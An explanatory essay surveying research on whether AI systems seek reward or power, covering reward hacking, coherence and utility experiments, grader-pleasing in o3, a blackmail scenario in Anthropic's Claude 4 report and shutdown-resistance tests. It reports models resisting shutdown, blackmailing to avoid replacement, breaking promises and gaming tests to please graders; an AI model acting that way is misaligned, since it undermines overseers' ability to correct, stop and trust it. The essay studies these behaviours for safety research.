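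Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is mostly processing trash and cans, so the button strengthens routines for recognizing trash and putting it away. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes these changes. It could seize the button, but it has learned to tidy, and pressing the button over and over would train it to press buttons instead. Less trash would get put away, so the robot leaves the button alone. Turner uses Bostrom's point about goal preservation to argue that this kind of failure is unlikely. But Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, remarked that the robot might want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values, which would be a classic case of seeking power.

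Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who use birth control for the sake of other things they value. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek the goal, red objects or reward, and the reward alone doesn't determine which of these agents the developers get.

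Turner's argument is good against the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition, but it is weaker as a forecast. A network that learns to plan could learn to plan for reward, even if the algorithm that trained it does no planning. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned about rewards and graders from text, so it may produce reasoning about reward that training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

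Cheating is not a reliable sign of reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a well-known game-playing agent that spun its boat in circles because this earned a high score. The agent exploited its reward without having any concept of reward. A reward-seeking language model, by contrast, might consider rigging its program to pass the tests, conclude that a grader would probably notice, and write an honest program. This is the behavior the developers wanted, but it might change if the model expected no grader to look. Early tests for this motive have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model.

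### Which habits spread during training

Researchers have begun to quantify these arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can find and change the part of training that is spreading an unwanted trait. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training setups.

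Selection during training can quickly spread a behavior that earns more reward. As a simplified example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in one attempt out of ten, and those attempts earn 20 percent more reward than the others. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises to 41 percent after 10 rounds and 81 percent after 20. If the behavior starts in one attempt per million, it takes about 76 rounds to reach half of all attempts, and if it never appears, selection can't spread it.

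A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose developers run 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly across environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one gets 100 rounds of reinforcement. With 1,000 environments, it gets one. The habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds either way. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to dominate, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate.

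In 2022, Turner wrote that training on mazes and training on sonnets might both reinforce thoughts about reward, but that such training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks themselves. A habit of working out what the user wants and doing it is also useful in nearly every environment, at least where the grader rewards it. Varied training therefore favors general strategies, and the good ones may prevail if they are common enough when reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which a model's traits before reinforcement learning affect which traits the training amplifies.

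These findings affect how AI could go wrong more than whether it could. A trained model may learn a goal that nobody chose, as in Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story. The scoring rule still matters because training adjusts the model to score higher, so a flaw in the rule can shape the model even if the model's reasoning never involves the score.

### Knowing what people want

Wiener's broom and Yudkowsky's wish device cause disasters because they cannot predict what people would object to, but language models can. In 2019 Drexler expected machine learning to produce models that could predict human approval, and by 2023 he thought this had happened. An AI system that made any attempt to serve people could use such a model to determine that turning everything into paperclips is unacceptable. He also noted that most AI nightmare scenarios involve felonies, so consulting the law would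 help.

In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that recent language models should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He read their older work as claiming that it would be hard to write an explicit function that judges outcomes about as people do. Programmers couldn't define "happiness" in code, and Yudkowsky's man at the burning building couldn't list everything he wanted for his mother. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, could judge most ordinary outcomes about as well as a typical person, and programmers could use its judgments in other software. Barnett said he wasn't accusing MIRI of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He argued that people had obtained a usable function well before superintelligence, although MIRI's writings had made this sound difficult.

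Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into a system's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, since it helps with something that was never the main obstacle. In a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he explained that the essay was about how much information a human wish contains, and that a superintelligence could of course predict what people want. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, had made the same distinction in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

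Yudkowsky is right that understanding people doesn't imply caring about them, since a con artist understands his victims very well. But Barnett is right that a model we can use to judge plans is worth having. In the paperclip example, a designer had to assign a weight to the river, then to the groundwater, and so on. A language model asked to review the factory's plans would probably object to poisoning either, even if nobody had listed them in advance. This removes much of the work of specifying what matters, which the older stories made look hopeless.

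How much a judge helps depends on how hard another system searches for its mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong about one plan in 1,000. If a planner proposes a single ordinary plan, the judge will probably be right. If the planner instead picks the highest-rated of a million plans, the judge's rating becomes another proxy objective. About 1,000 of the plans will have the wrong rating, and the chosen plan could easily be one of them.

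Models' behavior also provides some evidence about their preferences. Developers train models to act on their knowledge of what people approve of, and in ordinary use the models mostly do. This is better evidence against the classic problem than any answers a model gives to ethics questions. But it comes from systems that people can still correct, and an agent with a bad goal could behave well for as long as people could stop it.

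### Many services or one agent

In a 2019 report, Drexler instead expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing range of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical advice, each built for particular tasks. One service would be developing new services. AI could then speed up its own progress without any system rewriting itself, because some systems would automate steps of AI research and others would incorporate the results. Drexler also separated learning from acting. For example, a company can pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, train a new version and install it, so an individual car doesn't need to learn while it drives.

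When he looked back at the report in 2023, he thought this framework still fit well, but one general technology now provided many of the services. The same language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a single general agent would be too complicated to be attractive, and he conceded that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He found language models only partly reassuring. They showed that a system could be intelligent without having goals, but a model that can imitate any character can imitate a dangerous one, and might then act as that character would.

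Drexler's alternative to the single agent was what he called an open agency. If a company wants to build a factory, for example, several models propose plans, other models criticize and compare them, and people use these assessments to choose a plan. Separate agents then carry out the steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors check the results and people revise the plan. Drexler argued that this arrangement makes some of the classic difficulties easier to handle. People can change the goal by changing the prompt given to the planning models. The plans also have to pass from one system to another, so they can't stay hidden inside a single network, and people can reject any plan that is poorly explained. A plan that would poison a river would have to get past the models assigned to find such problems.

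One very capable model could fill all the roles in this arrangement, which makes it compatible with general-purpose AI but means the critics could share the same mistakes. If five independent critics each miss a certain flaw 20 percent of the time, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five copies of one model with the same blind spot all miss it 20 percent of the time. Copies might also cooperate with a bad plan. Drexler proposed varying the models' training, information and roles, making critics compete to find faults, and giving them no memory of earlier dealings with one another. This is sensible, but it gets harder when most of the best models learn from similar text with similar methods.

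A more serious objection comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), in which the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems which act for themselves will beat systems which only advise, because they don't have to wait for people. He also expected them to become more intelligent, since an agent can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run. Drexler accepted that a single agent may suit quick tasks such as driving. But he thought that on a large project, where human organizations keep planning, execution and auditing apart, merging them into one opaque process would waste more effort than it saved. This may hold for a factory, but much of the work that people now give to AI, such as rewriting a large program over a weekend, falls between a quick task and a project of that size, and customers have chosen speed for a lot of it.

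Drexler never claimed that nobody would build dangerous agents. His proposal requires people to deploy enough well-organized AI to make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and he thought this might take a level of cooperation that is hard to reach.

### Agents that work for hours

The language models that Drexler described in 2023 produced text and stopped. To make an agent, developers connect a model to tools and run it in a loop. The model gets a task and writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, often rewarding only the final result.

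METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how far this has gone. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's original plot, the horizons of the best models doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

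The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more secure than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

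Real work is also much messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons estimated from benchmark scores, at an 80 percent success rate, were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data on AI performance and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Models also do worse when success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Even so, the newest models had improved on this kind of work, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar."

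These results make part of the classic picture plausible again, because systems that succeed at long tasks tend to steer toward outcomes. Carlsmith's example of an AI with only ten minutes to work now describes fewer systems. But a time horizon measures ability, not what an agent would do if the task never ended. Most of METR's tasks are bounded, so an agent could do very well on them without having any goal that extends past the last test. The weakness on judgment also matters, because taking power from people would require good decisions in unfamiliar situations, with no automatic check on whether each step had worked.

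### Amodei against Yudkowsky and Soares

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, criticized the pessimistic version of the case for power-seeking in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). It holds that training on many tasks will teach AI that power is useful nearly everywhere, so AI will end up seizing it. Amodei called this a "vague conceptual argument" with hidden assumptions and said people had mistaken it for proof. In his experience, neat stories about how training will generalize often turn out to be wrong.

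He singled out the assumption that a model must be fixed on one coherent, narrow goal and pursue it by whatever means work best. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found models to be psychologically much more complicated. Models get a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from pretraining, and later training seems mostly to select among these characters instead of creating a new goal. Developers can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to derive its methods entirely from the goal.

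Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They agree that nobody writes the goals of modern AI, but consider this worse than if somebody did. Engineers understand the algorithm that adjusts billions of parameters, but not what the resulting parameters do, so they can't look up a model's goals or edit them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. The taste matched evolution's "objective" only until people had other sweet things to eat. They expect a superintelligence to have similarly odd preferences, which would become clear only once it could create new options.

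Amodei's point about complicated motives is a good objection to the paperclip maximizer, but it doesn't fully answer this argument, because an agent with a thousand strange preferences can still leave people out. His point about methods answers more of it. In Carlsmith's terms, training can make an agent strongly dislike what it would have to do to gain power, whatever its goals are. The evolutionary comparison also has a weakness, because nobody was checking evolution's results, whereas developers can test a model, change its training data and train it again. They also start from a network that already has human concepts. But they can't test the model in the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, where it could take over and knows it.

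Amodei finds a more moderate version of the argument plausible, in which training is so unpredictable that some models will develop strange and persistent motives. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. Some such motives could lead it to seek power, though not inevitably. He therefore wants developers to train models to have a good and stable character, study their internal workings and monitor them in use. Yudkowsky and Soares think none of this will work in time, and call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

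## Experiments on whether models have stable goals

Amodei thinks language models have many humanlike motives, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange ones that nobody chose. The agent in the classic problem always pursues a single goal. Researchers have tested how closely trained models resemble that agent by repeating tasks to see whether a model fails the same way each time, asking models to choose between outcomes, and changing a model's beliefs to see whether its actions change too.

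### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. With squared errors, the two add up exactly:

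error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10, and each model below gives its listed answers equally often:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 or 16 | 10 | 0 | 36 | 100% |
| 5 or 9 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 9.9 or 10.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". It doesn't depend on how large the errors are, so the model that answers 9.9 or 10.1 gets the same score as the one that answers 4 or 16.

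The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included questions about science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected, as well as software repairs (SWE-bench). They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split that works with probabilities. For software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed and compared the result with passing all of them.

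Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain part of this, because models tend to reason longer about harder questions. So the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, and found much more error-incoherence in the longer half of attempts, though both halves were about equally accurate. This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model that gets stuck may both reason longer and guess. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

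Averaging several attempts also helped. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so averaging four cuts it to a quarter. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next.

The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency fell slightly or stayed about the same, and the trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

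Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They made an exception for models trained on a badly specified objective, where the bias from that objective could come to dominate as the model gets better at everything else. They believed their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so their study doesn't cover the case that matters most for the classic problem.

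### Whether test errors reveal goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, argues that lacking an ability is different from being inclined to do something else. It says this about the small networks in the toy experiment, but the point applies to most of the study. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a mistaken belief about chemistry, which tells us almost nothing about its goals. The safety questions are more relevant to goals, although answering a question about disconnection is different from acting to prevent it.

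The critique also objects to using a ratio. A superintelligence with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it rarely made errors, while a broken program that always gives the same output would count as coherent. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

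Hägele and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, a system whose state changes step by step, and almost no such systems optimize a fixed goal. The critique's reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, is that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. Training doesn't choose among possible systems at random, as Turner argued about other arguments based on counting possible AI systems.

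In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the original data and found a more specific problem with the results on size. In the multiple-choice tests of open models, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

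This can make a better model look less consistent. Suppose a small model gets the same 50 of 100 questions wrong every time and answers the rest correctly 80 percent of the time. On average, it makes 60 errors per pass through the questions, and 10 of them are departures from its usual answer, so its score is 10/60, or 17 percent. A larger model gets only 10 questions wrong every time and answers the rest correctly 90 percent of the time. It makes 19 errors, and 9 of them are departures, so its score is 47 percent, even though it changes its answers less often.

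Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three model families. The result was the same on GPQA. This is good evidence against the claim that larger models are less consistent on hard questions.

They didn't retest the finding about longer reasoning, and the flaw they identified probably doesn't explain it. The flaw raises the score as accuracy improves, but models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. Accuracy hardly changed in the comparison within each question. The finding therefore looks more secure than the one about size, but it is still about errors.

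Graham and colleagues also tested newer models with a different method. They wrote 175 questions that were either high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, so that there would be little reason for a model's answers to conflict. One question was what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question.

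This doesn't contradict the finding about long reasoning, because the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to low. Graham and colleagues also warn that a low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. Their questions resemble ones that developers train models to answer well, so the models may have learned standard replies.

Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave were much less consistent. One model trained to write insecure code, which earlier research found made it misaligned in other ways too, averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions. Another was trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier research had described it as adopting his persona. But it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Researchers use such models to represent misaligned agents, but the models may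 be poor stand-ins for an agent with one stable goal.

### Choices that fit a utility function

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. The team asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The team usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options because some models favor one letter.

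They then looked for utilities that would predict the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the language model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ converts the gap between the average utilities into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x 84 percent of the time. If the model's choices followed no pattern, or if it preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x, no set of utilities would predict the comparisons that the researchers had left out when fitting them.

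The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as an expected utility maximizer would. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

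Some preferences were troubling. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own well-being mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles Bostrom's argument about goal preservation, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that models actively resist change. More reassuringly, larger models tended to assign low utility to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

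The rankings changed little when the questions were presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options and placed the questions after long software logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the resulting utilities were closely correlated with the originals.

Later researchers made changes that affected the results more. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison that offered one. The apparent exchange rate between Japanese and American lives may therefore have arisen partly because the model had no real preference but had to pick a letter. Graham and colleagues also cite Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, who found that models that chose A over B often didn't choose an improved version of A over B. Trhlik and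 colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing.

A forced choice also can't reveal whether an agent's preferences are complete, the assumption Thornley questioned. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first, which they interpret as indifference. It took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. But if the model kept answering "A" over a wide range of prices, this would look more like one of Thornley's preferential gaps.

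*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when models estimate what a person would pay. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth $10 to them. The models' answers violated this kind of consistency, and no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

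### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A consistent ranking is dangerous only if it affects what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted an average of 94 percent of the held-out choices, which supports the original finding about consistency.

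They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In the prompt, they presented the task as a competition and promised that, if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either near the top or near the bottom. Three other models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

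Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models were able to do better, since they produced the better piece 77 percent of the time when explicitly urged to try hard. They did worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and those pieces won only 40.5 percent of comparisons.

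This is strong evidence that a ranking from forced choices need not act as a motive. Models may still have motives, since they responded to an appeal for effort and to harmful causes. Preferences can also affect behavior other than writing quality. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices described their later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

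### Giving versions of o3 opposite beliefs

If an agent has a goal, its actions should change when it learns that a different action would achieve the goal better. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used this idea to test whether models try to please their graders. A reward-seeking model can behave just as users want during training, so the researchers made models believe that graders and users wanted different things.

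Telling a model in a prompt that users and graders want different things doesn't work well. In one such test, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy of a model learned that graders reward a compact way of building lists in code and that users prefer explicit loops, while another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what users and graders wanted, without showing an AI acting on it, so the models couldn't just copy the behavior.

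Højmark and colleagues had the grader and another party favor different styles, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users want it too. They measured how much more often the model used a style when it believed the grader favored it than when it believed the other party did. They repeated this with three coding styles. They also tested conflicts involving OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, made-up European laws.

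To check the method, they trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which party a version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks. The researchers give several possible reasons, including that the original model already leaned toward graders.

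They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, but there was little change in conflicts that didn't involve a grader. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions just absorbed the documents better, which should have increased the effect for every party.

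The researchers also used a task in which o3 has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish the work only by breaking the promise. The versions broke it at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually did what it thought the grader rewarded, acting in opposite ways under opposite beliefs. A fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises wouldn't produce this pattern. People infer goals in the same way. Someone who drives to the office but takes the train when the road is closed is probably trying to get to work. The pattern also appeared in a task about falsifying reports and with coding styles that don't affect whether a program works, which suggests that training had produced an aim broader than any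 one trick.

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, and most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The right belief made the model behave much better, which a developer might find encouraging, but the model's honesty would then depend on what it thought the grader rewarded.

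Training that rewards cheating made models' beliefs about the grader affect their behavior more. Redwood Research had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted gpt-oss-120b's use of one coding style by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points before and 15 after.

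The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain in two of the four main sets of tasks. Training on the documents might have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. Reinforcement learning may not produce reward-seeking in every model, as vigji's failure to replicate an effect in Olmo 3 suggests.

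Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish between pleasing the grader as a final goal and as an instrumental one. A model might seek approval for its own sake or to stop developers from changing some other goal. The two kinds of model would behave alike while a grader was present, but the second would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it.

### A steady aim with scattered results

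These results are compatible because a model can pursue the same goal every time and still fail in different ways. In the bias and variance example, the model that answers 4 or 16 could be aiming at 10 every time. Similarly, a model that always tries to satisfy its grader might give a different wrong answer to a hard science question on each attempt. Its errors would be mostly variance, but its behavior would change predictably if it came to believe that the grader rewarded something else.

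Such a model could also rank kayaks and poverty rates consistently without working any harder for the outcomes it ranks highly. Its answers might reflect patterns it learned from text, while its actions depend more on the task and on what it expects someone to reward. It would then not be much like a paperclip maximizer, but it would still have an aim its developers didn't intend, at least in some settings.

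None of these experiments measures how far into the future a model's goals extend, or what it would give up to achieve them. A single-letter answer shows which outcome a model picks, but doesn't show whether the model would spend a week working toward it. The coding tasks end, so they can't show whether a model would keep gathering resources in a task that never ended. The tests also can't rule out hidden goals, although *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes current evidence of deliberate scheming as limited and hard to interpret.

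An agent that adopts a new goal for each task could still do serious harm if it pursued one of those goals single-mindedly for several days. The experiments on repeated answers compare separate attempts, so they don't show whether an agent keeps to one goal within a single long run.

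## Experiments on whether models cause harm to reach a goal

According to the classic argument, a capable agent will use harmful means to reach its goal if those means work and its goal includes no penalty for the harm. Researchers can't test this on a superintelligence, but they can give a weaker system a goal, make a harmful or forbidden way of reaching it available, and count how often the system uses it.

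### Boats, tomatoes and trees

The early examples came from agents trained in games and simulations. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, an agent controlled a boat in a racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race. It scored higher than human players did on average.

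Researchers call this specification gaming, a term close in meaning to reward hacking. In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad mentions an agent that lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block, so it turned the block over instead of stacking it.

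The score was wrong in these cases, but in goal misgeneralization it may be fine. The agent learns a goal that matches the score only in the situations it trained on, so fixing the score, which would have stopped the boat from circling, wouldn't help. The agent that collected keys and ignored chests comes from a 2022 study of this failure. In another study that year, an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop as fast as possible, and in new environments it cut down the forest.

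These agents were small networks that learned one game from scratch, without understanding what a race is for or why anyone would want a forest. Marklund and colleagues note that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective. The tree-cutting agent also did badly on its own objective because it ran out of trees, whereas the agent in the classic problem achieves its goal. The early cases are good evidence that a score can unintentionally diverge from its purpose, but they can't show whether a system that understood people's objections would carry on anyway.

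Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, an example from Russell. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence against the scenario, but it is weak evidence because the model was only answering a question. Later experiments gave models tasks to carry out.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

Thorstad's paper on the shutdown problem describes one of the best-known of these experiments, from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4. The model read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic also tested 16 models in similar staged scenarios in a study of what it called "agentic misalignment", and models from several developers chose harmful acts in at least some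 of them.

The blackmail fits the classic prediction, but other explanations are possible. The model may have acted to keep running so that it could finish its assigned work, as Bostrom's argument for self-preservation predicts. Its goal may have been to keep running for its own sake, which the classic argument doesn't require. Or it may have continued the story in the most natural way. Language models are trained on a great many stories, and a reader who finds a secret and a deadline in the same set of emails expects them to be connected.

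Experimenters can separate the first two explanations by varying whether the model has an assigned goal and whether anyone threatens to replace it. Anthropic's study included comparisons of this kind. If a model blackmails someone only when shutdown would stop its work, it is probably using blackmail as a means to its goal. If the threat of replacement alone is enough, the blackmail has another cause. Neither comparison rules out the story explanation, because the emails still contain the affair and the deadline when the goal is removed.

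### Math problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, ran a simpler test. According to Thorstad, it gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered more problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

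Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown more in some models than in others. When the user's instructions told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2 percent when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

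Researchers at Google DeepMind then investigated why models resist shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting when the researchers stated plainly that complying with shutdown took priority. The models also complied every time when the researchers removed the conflict by asking them to shut down only after finishing the problems.

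Thorstad also reports the most informative of the team's variations, in which the researchers told the models they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model with a survival drive should have resisted more, but the models stopped resisting. This is good evidence that survival for its own sake did not drive these models, at least not strongly enough to outweigh a clear request.

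An independent replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, found similar results. A participant in a one-week research course ran o4-mini 100 times with an instruction to allow shutdown, and the model resisted in about 15 percent of runs, compared with 23 percent in Palisade's tests. With DeepMind's clearer wording, it resisted in none of another 100 runs. That sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 2 or 3 percent, and the replication covered only one model.

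People disagreed about what this meant for the classic problem. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one of the researchers distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its current task. In the general form, training has made the model protect itself in any situation. He thought the narrow form fully explained the results and was much less worrying, because people who can set a model's goals in each session can also tell it which limits take priority.

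A critic replied that the narrow form is the classic argument, since a machine doesn't need a lasting wish to survive if it concludes in each new session that shutdown would hurt its current goal. The critic also thought that instructions could stop only the behavior they mention, and that nobody could list every harmful way to reach a goal in a prompt.

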